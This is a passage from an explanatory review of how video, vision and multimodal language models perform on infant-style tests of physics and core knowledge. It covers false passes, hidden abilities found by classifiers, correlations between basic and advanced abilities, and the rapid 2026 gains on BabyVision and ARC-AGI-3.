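But a model's error at the moment of a violation can have a cause other than the violation. In one pair of videos from the original IntPhys, three of the four models that Xu and Cai tested had a larger error at that moment for the possible video than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai suspect that this was because only the possible video contained a moving object at that point. If so, the models were responding to how hard the movement was to predict.

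### A ball that stops or falls

Hristov and colleagues designed an experiment that separates movement from physical law. In their simulated videos, a ball drops towards a platform that is either solid or has a gap in it. When the ball reaches the height of the platform, it either stops or keeps falling. V-JEPA 2 receives the first 12 frames, while the ball is still in the air, and predicts an internal code for the other 36. The researchers made 256 versions with different ball sizes, colours, positions and camera angles.

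Stopping is normal on a solid platform and impossible over a gap, while falling is normal through a gap and impossible through a platform. A model that understood this would have a higher error for whichever event was impossible. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error for stopping in both settings:

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
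| Gap | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The average surprise score was +0.0069 over the gap and −0.0067 on the platform. V-JEPA 2's error for a stopping ball was just as high on the platform as over the gap, so testing only the gap would have produced a false pass, wrongly suggesting that the model expects unsupported objects to fall. A model that only expected a moving object to keep moving would produce this pattern, though the experiment doesn't establish that this is the cause.

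Hristov and colleagues also tested whether prediction error could work as an alarm for impossible events. An alarm has no matched video for comparison, so it has to flag any video whose error exceeds a fixed threshold. They chose the threshold that worked best on 24 separate versions and applied it unchanged to the 256. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of impossible videos it flags and the share of possible videos it doesn't flag.

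| Setting | Impossible videos caught | Possible videos let through | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap | 99.2% | 62.1% | 80.7% |
| Solid platform | 54.3% | 0% | 27.1% |
| Both | 76.8% | 31.1% | 53.9% |

Every ball that landed normally on the platform set off the alarm. The overall figure of 53.9% is slightly better than guessing, but it combines one setting in which the alarm looks useful with another in which it is misleading.

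This is a single kind of simulated scene, so it doesn't show how often prediction error misleads elsewhere. IntPhys 2 already has some protection against a false pass, because its crossed sets of videos reverse which event counts as impossible. Concept Hacking, a method for testing language models, similarly changes a task so that a misleading shortcut gives the wrong answer. A false pass is more of a danger in tests without such reversals, or when engineers want to use surprise as a warning signal.

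*Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* (Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026) raised a similar doubt about V-JEPA's earlier successes. An object that teleports breaks a law of physics, but its motion is also rare in ordinary video. That rarity alone could make a model register surprise, even if it had no knowledge of objects. To separate these explanations, Hu and colleagues flipped videos left to right, turned them upside down or played them backwards. All three changes preserve the general statistics of movement. Flipping a video left to right also leaves the physics intact, but turning it upside down or reversing it makes events that involve gravity or momentum implausible.

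On GRASP, a set of simulated videos about gravity, collisions and hidden objects, V-JEPA behaved as if it understood the difference, showing surprise at the upside-down and reversed videos but not at the mirror images. On the original IntPhys it did the opposite, showing surprise only at the mirror images. This makes it harder to treat V-JEPA's 98.3% score on IntPhys as evidence of understanding.

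Mirroring a video changes neither the physics nor the movement statistics, so neither explanation predicts surprise at a mirror image, and V-JEPA must have been responding to something else in those videos. The result also doesn't show that V-JEPA fails at object permanence, which IntPhys tests with hidden objects, not upside-down scenes. Hu and colleagues presented the work as a conference poster without effect sizes, and they are still extending it to other models. For now, the result is a good reason to doubt that the 98.3% score reflects a general grasp of physics.

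### The same score with different answers

A model can also match people's accuracy while getting different questions right. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, studied this with Physion, a benchmark of 1,200 test clips in eight kinds of scene, such as falling dominoes and collapsing towers. The viewer sees about the first second and a half of a clip and predicts whether two particular objects will touch. About 100 people had judged each clip. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on V-JEPA 2's internal activity, using about 8,000 other clips with the answers supplied, and repeated the training from eight random starting points.

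The model was right 73.2% of the time and people 74.2%. To see whether they gave the same answers, Li and colleagues compared the majority vote of the eight classifiers with that of the people. The two votes differed on 26.4% of clips. When the researchers split the people at random into two halves, the halves' majority votes differed on only 4.8%.

Li and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

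κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of clips on which the two sides agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With two possible answers, c is about 0.5. For two halves of the human group, p is 0.952, which gives a kappa of about 0.90. For the model and people, p is 0.736, which gives about 0.47. The exact published values are 0.906 and 0.484.

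The contrast is real, but it exaggerates how unusual the model is. The value of 0.906 compares two crowds of about 50, and voting removes most individual mistakes, so one person would agree with a crowd less often. The model's mistakes are also clearly related to people's. If their errors were independent, the model and people would disagree on a little under 40% of clips at these accuracies, but they disagreed on 26.4%.

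The differences between scene types are more informative than the overall score. V-JEPA 2 beat people by 11.8 percentage points on linking scenes, which Li and colleagues class as a geometry problem, but trailed them by 10.5 points on dominoes, where one event has to cause the next. Its dominoes score was 58.2%, not far above guessing. On the clips that most people got wrong, people averaged 30.7%, well below chance, so something in those clips misled them. The model averaged 50.4% on the same clips, about what guessing would produce.

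Li and colleagues think the model relies on regularities in the visible scene and does little to simulate what happens next. They found that disagreement between the model and people was 10.5% on the few clips in which the objects were already touching when the video stopped, and 26.8% on the rest. Features visible before the cut-off did not help predict where the model and people would disagree, but features of the later outcome, such as the length of the chain of events, did. The later outcome also determines the right answer, which weakens this second piece of evidence.

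Some of the difference may come from the classifiers rather than from V-JEPA 2. They were right on about 91% of their training clips, which suggests they partly learned details of those clips. An unusual method is also not in itself a defect, as Millière and Rathkopf argued about machines that add in their own way. A robot that predicts collisions as well as people do is useful whatever method it uses. But a user who knows only the overall score would probably trust the robot too much around dominoes.

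### Physics inside video generators

False failures are harder to find, because researchers have to look for an ability that the model's answers don't reveal. Esmati and colleagues looked inside three video generators, WAN, LTX and CogVideoX, which make a video by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. To find out how the generators represent existing videos, they ran this process in reverse, turning each video back into noise, and recorded the network's internal activity along the way. They then trained classifiers on these recordings to judge whether a video was plausible.

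On IntPhys and InfLevel, the classifiers were right 81.3% of the time with WAN, compared with 71.4% for a version of V-JEPA 2. The generators work on a compressed code rather than directly on pixels, and classifiers given only this code performed at chance. The generators' own processing must therefore have made the information easy to read. Esmati and colleagues could also recover a thrown ball's starting position and speed from all three generators, so the information included more than a yes or no.

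A classifier may find information that the generator makes little use of. Esmati and colleagues tested this by adding noise to one of WAN's 30 layers at a time while it generated a video, then measuring how implausible the video looked to their classifiers. Noise in the early layers, especially around layers 3 to 5, made the videos look most implausible, but the information was easiest to read around layer 22. They suggest that the generator establishes the physics early and that the physics becomes readable later. But noise in an early layer may simply spoil everything that follows, including the physics. They accept that their results don't prove that a generator represents physical laws.

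Esmati and colleagues rely on other research for their claim that generators' videos break those laws. Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight at the Event Boundary*, describe in detail how such videos go wrong. They filmed 62 real falls of a ball, a cube or a spinning top, cut each recording at the moment of release, and then had six generators continue the scene. In the clips the researchers checked by hand, Cosmos-Predict-2.5 never showed the object being released in 48 attempts, and MAGI-1 showed it once. An object left hanging in the air is the kind of event that surprises infants of four and a half months.

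Runway and Veo did much better, with the object falling and hitting something in 93.8% of clips. But the object typically hung in place before falling, for 1.73 seconds in Runway's videos and 0.94 in Veo's. If only the first second counts, Runway's release rate drops from 95.8% to 22.9%, so whether it passes depends on how long the researcher waits. Both generators received just one still frame and a description of the event, which may explain part of the delay. Once the object was released, the fall took 0.25 seconds in Runway's videos and 0.21 in Veo's, close to the real 0.20.

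Together, these studies don't establish that any one generator understands falling but can't show it, because they tested different generators. Esmati and colleagues' classifiers also did much worse on IntPhys 2, where there was less hidden knowledge to find.

### When a model has to answer in words

A multimodal language model may answer wrongly because it didn't perceive the event correctly, or because it did but couldn't put it into the right words.

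Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025), in *Pixels to Principles*, compared these possibilities on GRASP. They asked the models a yes-or-no question about whether each video was plausible. No model scored above 54% overall, whereas people scored about 80% in earlier research. Ballout and colleagues then trained classifiers on the output of each model's image-processing part, before it reaches the language model. The best classifier scored 85.0%. In all nine models they could examine this way, classifiers did better on the visual part than on the language model's final layer, so some of the information became harder to use between those two points.

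The 85% probably overstates how much the models had learned about physics. The classifiers were trained on labelled examples, and GRASP has only 16 kinds of physics scene. A classifier could learn to label a ball in mid-air at the end of one particular scene "impossible" without learning anything general about gravity. When Ballout and colleagues repeated the test on IntPhys 2, classifiers on both the visual and language parts of the models performed at chance. The need to answer in words may therefore explain some of the failure on GRASP, but it can't be the main reason those models failed IntPhys 2.

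Counting gives a clearer case. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model to count black stones in pictures of a Go board, using pictures with at most 49 stones. The model also learned the names of larger numbers by counting up to 99 characters in text. Its accuracy on pictures with 50 to 99 stones was still 0%. It often answered 49, or a small number such as five.

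Pang and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to detect from the model's internal activity whether each position on the board held a black stone. When they added up the detections, they got the correct total even for boards with 120 stones. This shows that the model's activity encoded where the stones were, but not that it encoded how many there were, because the researchers did the adding. A second test is better evidence about number. The model had to judge whether a picture and a list of characters contained the same quantity, and it was right more than 70% of the time for quantities it could not name, where guessing would give 50%.

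They also checked that the model's answers depended on the stone detections. On boards with fewer than 50 stones, hiding the internal activity for one to five stones lowered the model's answer by exactly the number hidden. Few studies that use classifiers also show that the model relies on the information the classifiers find.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, showed a similar pattern on smaller boards. Its counts became unreliable above about five stones, although its visual system still registered almost every stone. For someone who needs the stones counted, the model has still failed. Its wrong answers are a false failure only if an evaluator concludes from them that the model can't detect the stones or has no sense of quantity.

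One remedy is to let models answer without words. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *BabyVision* that children often solve visual puzzles by drawing on the picture before they can explain the solution. They adapted 280 questions from their visual test so that image and video generators could answer by tracing a path or circling a difference. The generators showed promise on following lines and spotting small differences but were not reliable. Image generators and language models are mostly different systems, so a generator's success wouldn't show that a language model had the same ability and couldn't express it. Showing that would require testing the same model with both written and drawn answers.

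### Comparing the problem in infants

Psychologists faced both problems first. Piaget's search task probably produced false failures in babies who could not yet coordinate their movements. Measuring looking time removed that obstacle, much as a classifier removes the need for a machine to answer in words. But a longer look is the baby's own response, whereas a classifier learns from correct answers that researchers supply, so some of the skill may belong to the classifier. The study of two-month-olds' brain activity is a closer parallel, and it too shows that information is present without showing that the baby uses it.

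The long dispute over looking time is about false passes, since Bogartz and colleagues attributed the infants' longer looks to familiarity. On this question, Baillargeon's control conditions favour the infants over V-JEPA 2. The infants' overall preference for the screen's full swing disappeared when the box stood outside the screen's path, but V-JEPA 2's error for stopping stayed higher even when Hristov and colleagues replaced the solid platform with a gap. The infant samples were small, but on the most important comparison, only the infants' behaviour changed with the physical situation.

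Averages can hide infants' responses too. Xu and Cai cite a 2016 experiment by Yeung, Denison and Johnson in which infants' total looking time showed no response to unexpected events, but the parts of the scene they looked at did. Unlike infants, a network doesn't get bored or tired, so Hristov and colleagues could run thousands of closely matched videos through one network, while Baillargeon's first experiment had 21 infants. Researchers can also alter a network's internal activity and see whether its answer changes.

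V-JEPA's success on the original IntPhys still shows that it can separate those possible videos from the impossible ones, which earlier networks could not do when a screen hid the violation. It is much weaker evidence that the model understands why they are impossible. To show that understanding, its surprise should appear at the violation and reverse when a change in the setting makes the same movement physically possible. V-JEPA 2 failed the second requirement in the experiment that tested it most directly.

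The poor results on IntPhys 2 have held up better, because methods with different faults mostly agree. Prediction error, yes-or-no answers and most classifiers all gave results at chance or not far above it. Punzo and colleagues' more powerful classifier is the main exception. Most of those networks probably had a poor grasp of the scenes. These studies didn't test newer multimodal models, which could be much better.

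A system can have an ability that a test failed to detect and still be unsafe to use. If a robot's visual system registers a glass wall but its controls don't use that information, the robot will still hit the wall. Evidence of the undetected ability is more useful for predicting how soon the system might succeed, because developers may need only to connect the existing ability to the system's behavior, which could be much quicker than teaching it from scratch.

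## Do advanced abilities in machines rest on infant ones?

If a machine's advanced abilities depend on infant ones, failing an infant test puts a ceiling on everything above it. LeCun's house-cat argument assumes this, as does the broader view that infant abilities are the foundation of intelligence. If they don't depend on them, a low score tells us little beyond the test itself. The two answers lead to different predictions:

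| | Advanced abilities rest on infant ones | They don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlations | Models that do better on basic tests do better on advanced ones, and none has the advanced ability alone | Some models are strong on advanced tests and weak on basic ones |
| Scaling | Basic abilities improve before advanced ones, or alongside them | Advanced abilities improve while basic ones lag |
| Training | Teaching a basic ability improves advanced ones | Teaching a basic ability improves little else |

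A correlation between a basic ability and an advanced one is fairly weak evidence that the advanced one depends on the basic one, because the same extra data can improve both. One clear case of the advanced ability without the basic one would be more informative, since it would refute the claim that the basic ability is necessary.

### CoreCognition

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, made the most direct attempt to check these predictions. Their benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 abilities. They ran 230 multimodal language models with 11 prompts, which gave 2,530 sets of results. According to an appendix, 219 models remained after they removed those that too often gave unusable answers.

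They ordered the abilities by the stages in Piaget's theory, leaving out the transitional stage between ages two and seven. The averages below come from their published scores for each ability. GPT-4o and o1 are OpenAI models from 2024, and o1 reasons at length before it answers.

| Stage | Abilities | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensorimotor (birth to 2) | Object boundaries, continuity, permanence, spatiality, perceptual constancy | 83.8% | 70.5% | 69.8% |
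| Concrete operational (from about 7) | Intuitive physics, perspective taking, conservation, hierarchical relations | 86.1% | 57.3% | 71.1% |
| Formal operational (from about 11) | Understanding intentions, mechanical reasoning, tool use | 87.2% | 86.5% | 90.3% |

Perceptual constancy means knowing that a ball does not shrink as it flies away, and conservation means knowing that pouring water into a wider glass does not change its amount. Both models roughly match people at the last stage and fall well short at the earlier ones. Li and colleagues call this a core knowledge deficit. But GPT-4o did worst at the middle stage, not the infant one. It slightly beat people on object boundaries, scored 52.9% on permanence against 88.1% for people, and did worst on perspective taking, with 43.1% against 92.0%.

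Across all the models, scores on several of the later abilities had correlations above 0.65 with each other. Many other correlations were below 0.4. Permanence, continuity, spatiality, perspective taking, conservation and intuitive physics had little relation to most later abilities. Li and colleagues concluded that the early abilities do not support the later ones in these models as they do in people.

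Another result in the same paper suggests the opposite. Scores on all but two of the 12 abilities, perspective taking and intuitive physics, predicted how well a model did on nearly all of 26 public benchmarks, and on nine higher-level abilities from another test, SEED-Bench. Li and colleagues present this as support for the idea that core knowledge is essential to advanced abilities. It is hard to use weak correlations as evidence that the link is missing and strong ones as evidence that it is essential, when both come from the same models.

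In straight-line fits of accuracy against model size, seven of the nine early and middle abilities improved significantly less with size than the formal operational ones, and perspective taking got worse. This fits the view that advanced abilities can grow without the basic ones. However, size is only a rough guide to capability. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT both have 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but Qwen2.5-VL averaged 68.3% and LLaVA-NeXT 56.3%.

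Reasoning at length made no significant difference to 10 of the 12 abilities. Most prompts didn't help either, but a short description of the concept being tested raised accuracy by more than 6%. So some of the failures were probably of performance rather than competence.

Some scores in the published table are probably in the wrong columns. The table lists QVQ-72B at 83% on perspective taking and 31% on understanding intentions, roughly the reverse of what most models scored, and several other rows have the same pattern. The rows for GPT-4o and o1 look correct.

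### What the weak correlations could hide

Random error makes any correlation look smaller. On 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points. If the models' true abilities also vary by about five points, half of the variation in scores is noise, and psychologists would give the test a reliability of 0.5. The effect on a correlation is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

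If the second test has a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.38. These reliabilities are illustrative, but a measured correlation below 0.4 can reflect a fairly strong link.

All ten proprietary models in the main table scored above 95% on tool use, so their scores vary too little to reflect differences in anything else. Weak models raise the correlations between abilities because they tend to fail at everything. When Li and colleagues included more of them, the correlations rose slightly.

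The order of CoreCognition's stages is a more serious problem. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris et al., 2026) treats permanence and continuity as parts of intuitive physics, whereas CoreCognition puts them a whole stage before it. CoreCognition also places understanding intentions in the final stage, giving the example of seeing that someone who reaches for a cup wants to drink. Yet the 11-month-olds who watched the Baby Intuitions videos already expected a moving shape to pursue a particular object.

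If intuitive physics and understanding intentions count as infant abilities, GPT-4o averages 70.9% on the seven early abilities and 69.0% on the five later ones, so its deficit on early abilities disappears. For o1, the gap shrinks to about five points (73.1% on early abilities and 78.5% on later ones). The headline finding therefore depends heavily on a disputed decision about which abilities develop first.

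The questions are also deliberately harder than the ones psychologists give to children. In one type of permanence question, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and moves the cups around. A model with object permanence could still answer wrongly because it lost track of the cup. GPT-4o's score of 52.9% therefore doesn't show that it lacks the object permanence of a five-month-old.

All these models predate 2026. *SpatialTree* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the correlation analysis on newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL. It sorts 27 spatial abilities into four levels, from judging distance and size up to guiding a robot's hand. As in CoreCognition, the lowest-level abilities were largely uncorrelated with one another, while the higher-level ones were correlated. But a few of the lowest did correlate with performance at higher levels, especially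 judging distance, judging size and matching the same point in two views. With only 13 models, any correlation below about 0.55 could easily be due to chance, so these results only weakly support either answer.

### Flipping the right answer

Li and colleagues devised Concept Hacking to catch false passes. They alter a picture so that the right answer flips, while the question and the irrelevant details stay the same. In one original picture, a bridge runs out to sea and only looks narrower in the distance. In the altered version, the bridge actually narrows. GPT-4o still explained the narrowing as an illusion created by converging lines.

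They made 45 such pairs and interpreted the results as follows:

- A model that gets both versions right has the core knowledge.
- A model that gets only the original right is using a shortcut.
- A model that gets the original wrong lacks the knowledge, whatever it does on the altered version.

Most models did better than chance on both versions but worse than people, and almost none did equally well on the two. One group of models did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered pictures, and another group did the reverse. A simpler explanation for both results may be that these models hardly used the pictures. The two versions have the same question and opposite answers, so a model that ignored the picture would always get exactly one of them right, and which one would depend on the answer it tended to give.

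Li and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts or keep their deficits, rather than moving towards understanding. Their evidence for this is thin. They acknowledge that vulnerability to Concept Hacking has no straightforward relation to model size, and the group that relied on shortcuts included many small models as well as GPT-4o. There were also only 45 pairs, fewer than four per ability, and a model that guessed on 45 two-option questions would usually score between 35% and 65%.

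Shortcuts make it hard to find a clear case of an advanced ability without a basic one. GPT-4o seems to be such a case, since it scored 96.9% on tool use and 52.9% on object permanence. But if it chose the right tools because the pictures resembled its training data, it may have neither ability in the full sense.

### Scores that rise and fall together

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a general intelligence underlies performance on all of them. Researchers now look for something similar in AI by measuring how much of the variation in models' scores a single factor can explain.

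Three papers found a stronger general factor in language models than psychologists usually find in people: Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Navasardyan and Davtyan's *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) used tests that are closer to CoreCognition and ask models about distances, positions and movement in pictures and videos.

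| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation one factor explains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Navasardyan and Davtyan | 51 | 12 | 55% |

According to Ilić and Gignac, the figure in people is typically 40% to 50%. For machines, they preferred the term "general achievement" to "general intelligence", partly because their tests weren't varied enough and left out spatial ability.

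The research organisation Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Because of this agreement, it combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index also gives a rough idea of how dated CoreCognition's models are. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129, while Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 161.

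Navasardyan and Davtyan's results are the hardest to reconcile with the view that basic abilities are separate in machines. The correlations among their 12 benchmarks were all positive and averaged 0.49. The main factor correlated at 0.95 with the same models' general capability, measured on nine other benchmarks. After they removed the effect of general capability, the average correlation among the physical and spatial tests fell to 0.25.

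### How both findings can be true

Part of the agreement between test scores comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose progress over time spreads scores on two tests by 15 points, and each test also varies by ten points for unrelated reasons. The correlation between the tests would be 15² / (15² + 10²) = 0.69, even if it were zero among models of the same age. Krakauer adds that developers train their models on much of the same internet text and try to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. In his data, the share of the variation in scores that one factor explained fell from 92% to 64% when reasoning models arrived, but the later figure comes from only four models.

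The choice of tests matters too, because general-factor studies mostly use tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* argues that these overlap heavily and that researchers need separate tests of basic cognitive abilities. Even in the study of physical and spatial tests, a typical correlation of 0.49 means that one test accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in another. A few abilities, such as tracking hidden objects, could therefore be nearly unrelated to even a strong general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a smaller second factor that hints at this. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics.

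The general factor in models' test scores doesn't show that advanced abilities rest on infant ones. More data and computing power could improve both separately. Psychologists have had the same argument about people since 1916, when Godfrey Thomson proposed that test scores correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities rather than on a single general ability. A model's general score is probably a better guide to its untested skills, including dangerous ones, than its score on an infant test, but it can miss skills that don't fit the general pattern.

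### What infant tests predict in people

The same limits apply to correlations between infant behavior and later intelligence. The best-studied predictors are how quickly a baby loses interest in a repeated picture, called habituation, and how strongly the baby then prefers a new one. Michael Kavšek's 2004 meta-analysis found an average correlation of about 0.37 between these measures and later IQ, so they account for about 14% of the variation in children's IQ. *Predictive coding and attention in developmental cognitive neuroscience* describes a meta-analysis in which habituation was the better predictor for low-risk infants, and preference for new pictures was better for high-risk infants, such as those born prematurely.

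Broader tests can predict later ability better, especially when given to older babies. *Neurodevelopmental outcomes in adolescents born very and extremely preterm* compared scores on a standard infant development test with scores on a reasoning test in adolescence. The correlation was 0.41 at three months, 0.71 at 12 months and 0.76 at 18 months. These figures come from only 19 to 23 children, all born very early. Some such children have lasting difficulties, which widens the range of ability in the group and can make correlations larger than among children in general.

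Neither result shows that understanding hidden objects makes a child cleverer. Habituation mainly reflects attention, memory and how fast a baby takes things in. Almost every healthy child comes to understand that hidden objects persist, so that understanding can't explain why one child later has a higher IQ than another. Like a working heart in an athlete, it could still be essential to all the abilities that develop later.

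This weakens the contrast Li and colleagues draw between machines and people. Their evidence that early abilities support later ones in people is the order in which children develop them, but their evidence that machines lack this link is correlations between models. A fair comparison would use the same measure for both. To find out whether a later ability depends on an earlier one, researchers need to change the earlier one and see what happens to the later one.

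### Training a basic ability

Xiao and colleagues did this by training a model on one basic spatial ability at a time. For comparison, another copy trained on the same amount of general data. The table shows the difference in score, in points, on four kinds of advanced task:

| Training added | Causal reasoning | Planning | Carrying out a goal | Open exploration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging distance | −1.1 | −0.9 | +3.4 | −0.4 |
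| Matching points between views | −5.4 | +2.2 | +2.6 | +9.4 |
| Judging size | −3.8 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| All three | −2.0 | +2.5 | +3.9 | +2.0 |

The paper describes this as strong transfer from low-level to high-level abilities, but training a single ability improved scores in only four of 12 cases. Training all three together worked better, improving scores on three of the four advanced tasks. The largest gain, 9.4 points from practice at matching views, is what we'd expect if exploring a scene depended partly on recognising the same place from a new angle. The falls in causal reasoning are hard to explain on that view.

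Experiments with toy blocks showed even less transfer. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on simulated towers of two to four blocks. Some copies learned by trial and error, others from correct examples. Copies trained to judge whether a tower was stable were right 94% to 97% of the time on new simulated towers, but only about 60% on photographs of real ones. Copies trained to slide a misplaced top block into position earned almost the maximum reward of 20. When the block lay on the floor beside the tower, they earned about zero, even though this task also required judging how far to move it sideways. Trial and error gave no clear advantage over correct examples, which is mild evidence against the idea that models need to act on the world to learn general physics. But most of these models made only one move at a time, so the experiment was a limited test of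 learning through action.

An older model that had learned to slide blocks was quicker to learn to judge stability than one that hadn't. A basic ability might therefore make an advanced one easier to learn without producing it immediately. A test given right after training on the basic ability would miss that benefit.

*Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025) comes closest to testing a true prerequisite. Some of its models were trained to judge whether block towers would stand, and others to work out causes and effects in block pyramids. For a three-block pyramid, the second task requires judging whether a two-block tower would stand. Models trained on the towers did not improve on the pyramids, and models trained on the pyramids did not learn to judge the towers. The pyramid-trained models had apparently learned to answer the harder question without gaining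 the simpler skill.

All these experiments added a little training to models that had already done most of their learning. Infants have core knowledge before they learn most other things, and it might help models more if they learned it early too. Li and colleagues suggest teaching models core knowledge before their main training. That would be a much better test, especially if researchers compared the result with an otherwise identical model that skipped the first step. It could show whether early foundations make advanced abilities more reliable. It already looks doubtful that machines need those foundations to acquire advanced abilities at all, so failing an infant test is poor evidence of a limit on a model's advanced abilities.

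## How fast the gaps have closed, and by what means

A low score on a child's test may not limit a model's other abilities, and it may not predict how the next few models will do on the same test either. In 2026, the best scores on two tests of this kind rose from poor to nearly perfect. This took about ten months for BabyVision, a set of picture puzzles, and about six for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. Both sets of designers had expected at least part of the gap to last.

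### BabyVision

In January 2026, Chen and colleagues released BabyVision, a set of 388 questions of 22 types, each about a single picture. The questions test whether a model can spot small differences, follow lines, understand three-dimensional shapes and recognise patterns. In one, tangled lines join three pieces of rubbish to three bins, and the model must match each piece to its bin. In others, it must count the blocks in a stack or identify the shadow that matches a figure. The researchers chose about 100 example pictures after consulting textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, then searched the internet for similar ones.

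The youngest people to take the test were three years old, despite its name. Eighty children from one school, 20 each at ages three, six, ten and 12, answered 20 of the questions during a 45-minute class. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all 388 questions and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

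On the children's 20 questions, most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points, or only about four questions. Some of the full test is also well beyond an infant. Even the adults scored only 77.8% on questions about unfolding a cube.

Chen and colleagues blamed what they call a verbalization bottleneck. In their view, the models turn a picture into something like a description before they reason about it, and lose whatever is hard to describe, such as the exact curve of an edge. When Gemini traced the line from a plastic cup to its bin, it described the route in words, switched to a different line at a crossing and chose the wrong bin. Larger models did only a little better. In one family, the score rose from 14.6% with 4 billion parameters to 22.2% with 235 billion. Chen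 and colleagues concluded that progress would probably require new designs that keep visual detail available throughout the reasoning.

By November, Alibaba had reported 82.0% for Qwen3.8 Max without tools, and Moonshot AI had reported 95.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which could write and run Python code. NVIDIA lists 85.7% for the earlier Kimi K3, also with Python.

| | Without tools | With Python |
| --- | --- | --- |
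| Adults | 94.1% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (January) | 49.7% | – |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 82.0% | – |
| Kimi K3 (July) | – | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | – | 95.4% |

The two columns measure different things. With Python, a model can enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or run a standard search program on a maze. The adults had no such tools, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's higher score doesn't show that it sees better than they do. Qwen3.8 Max is the fairer comparison, and its score closes nearly three-quarters of the original gap between the best model and adults. The difference between 82.0% and 95.4% also doesn't measure how much Python helps, because the scores come from different models.

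It is unclear whether any of this progress required the new designs that Chen and colleagues called for. Kimi's post on K3 mentions two new components, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, but neither is specific to vision. The step from K3 to K3.1 Pro is easier to interpret, because Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as the same model with much more training after the initial stage, including trial-and-error learning across "hundreds of downstream domains". Errors on BabyVision fell by about two-thirds between the two versions. If Moonshot tested both in the same way, the extra training was enough to produce that drop.

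### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar game. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games assume only core knowledge. Players need to know that objects persist, can collide and can hide one another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They also need simple geometry, such as the difference between inside and outside. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures.

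The score depends on how many actions a player takes, and time spent thinking doesn't count. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, then:

level score = (h / a)²

If the human baseline is ten actions, a model that also takes ten scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number, so a completed level earns at least about 4%. Later levels carry more weight, and in a five-level game the last counts five times as much as the first. Beating the human baseline earns some extra credit on a level, but the score for a game is capped at 100%.

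In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, at 0.5%. A model could have beaten that score by finishing only the first level of every game, even with three times as many actions as a person. The low scores therefore reflect a nearly complete failure to make progress, not just inefficient play.

The foundation behind the test says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it tried each game on ten members of the public and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The human baseline for a level comes only from people who completed it. A typical person would probably not score 100%, so a model that does has done better than the average player.

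The games require abilities that infants have, such as a notion of an object, but don't test them separately. A player who understood objects perfectly well would still fail if it couldn't guess the goal, remember the rules or plan ahead. The designers made the games turn-based so that the difficulty would come from reasoning, not perception.

An experiment from before the launch supports this interpretation. A team at Duke University wrote a harness, software that manages what a model sees and does, that let Claude Opus 4.6 run code to search the record of its past moves. On one game, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, so it must have been able to read the grid. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

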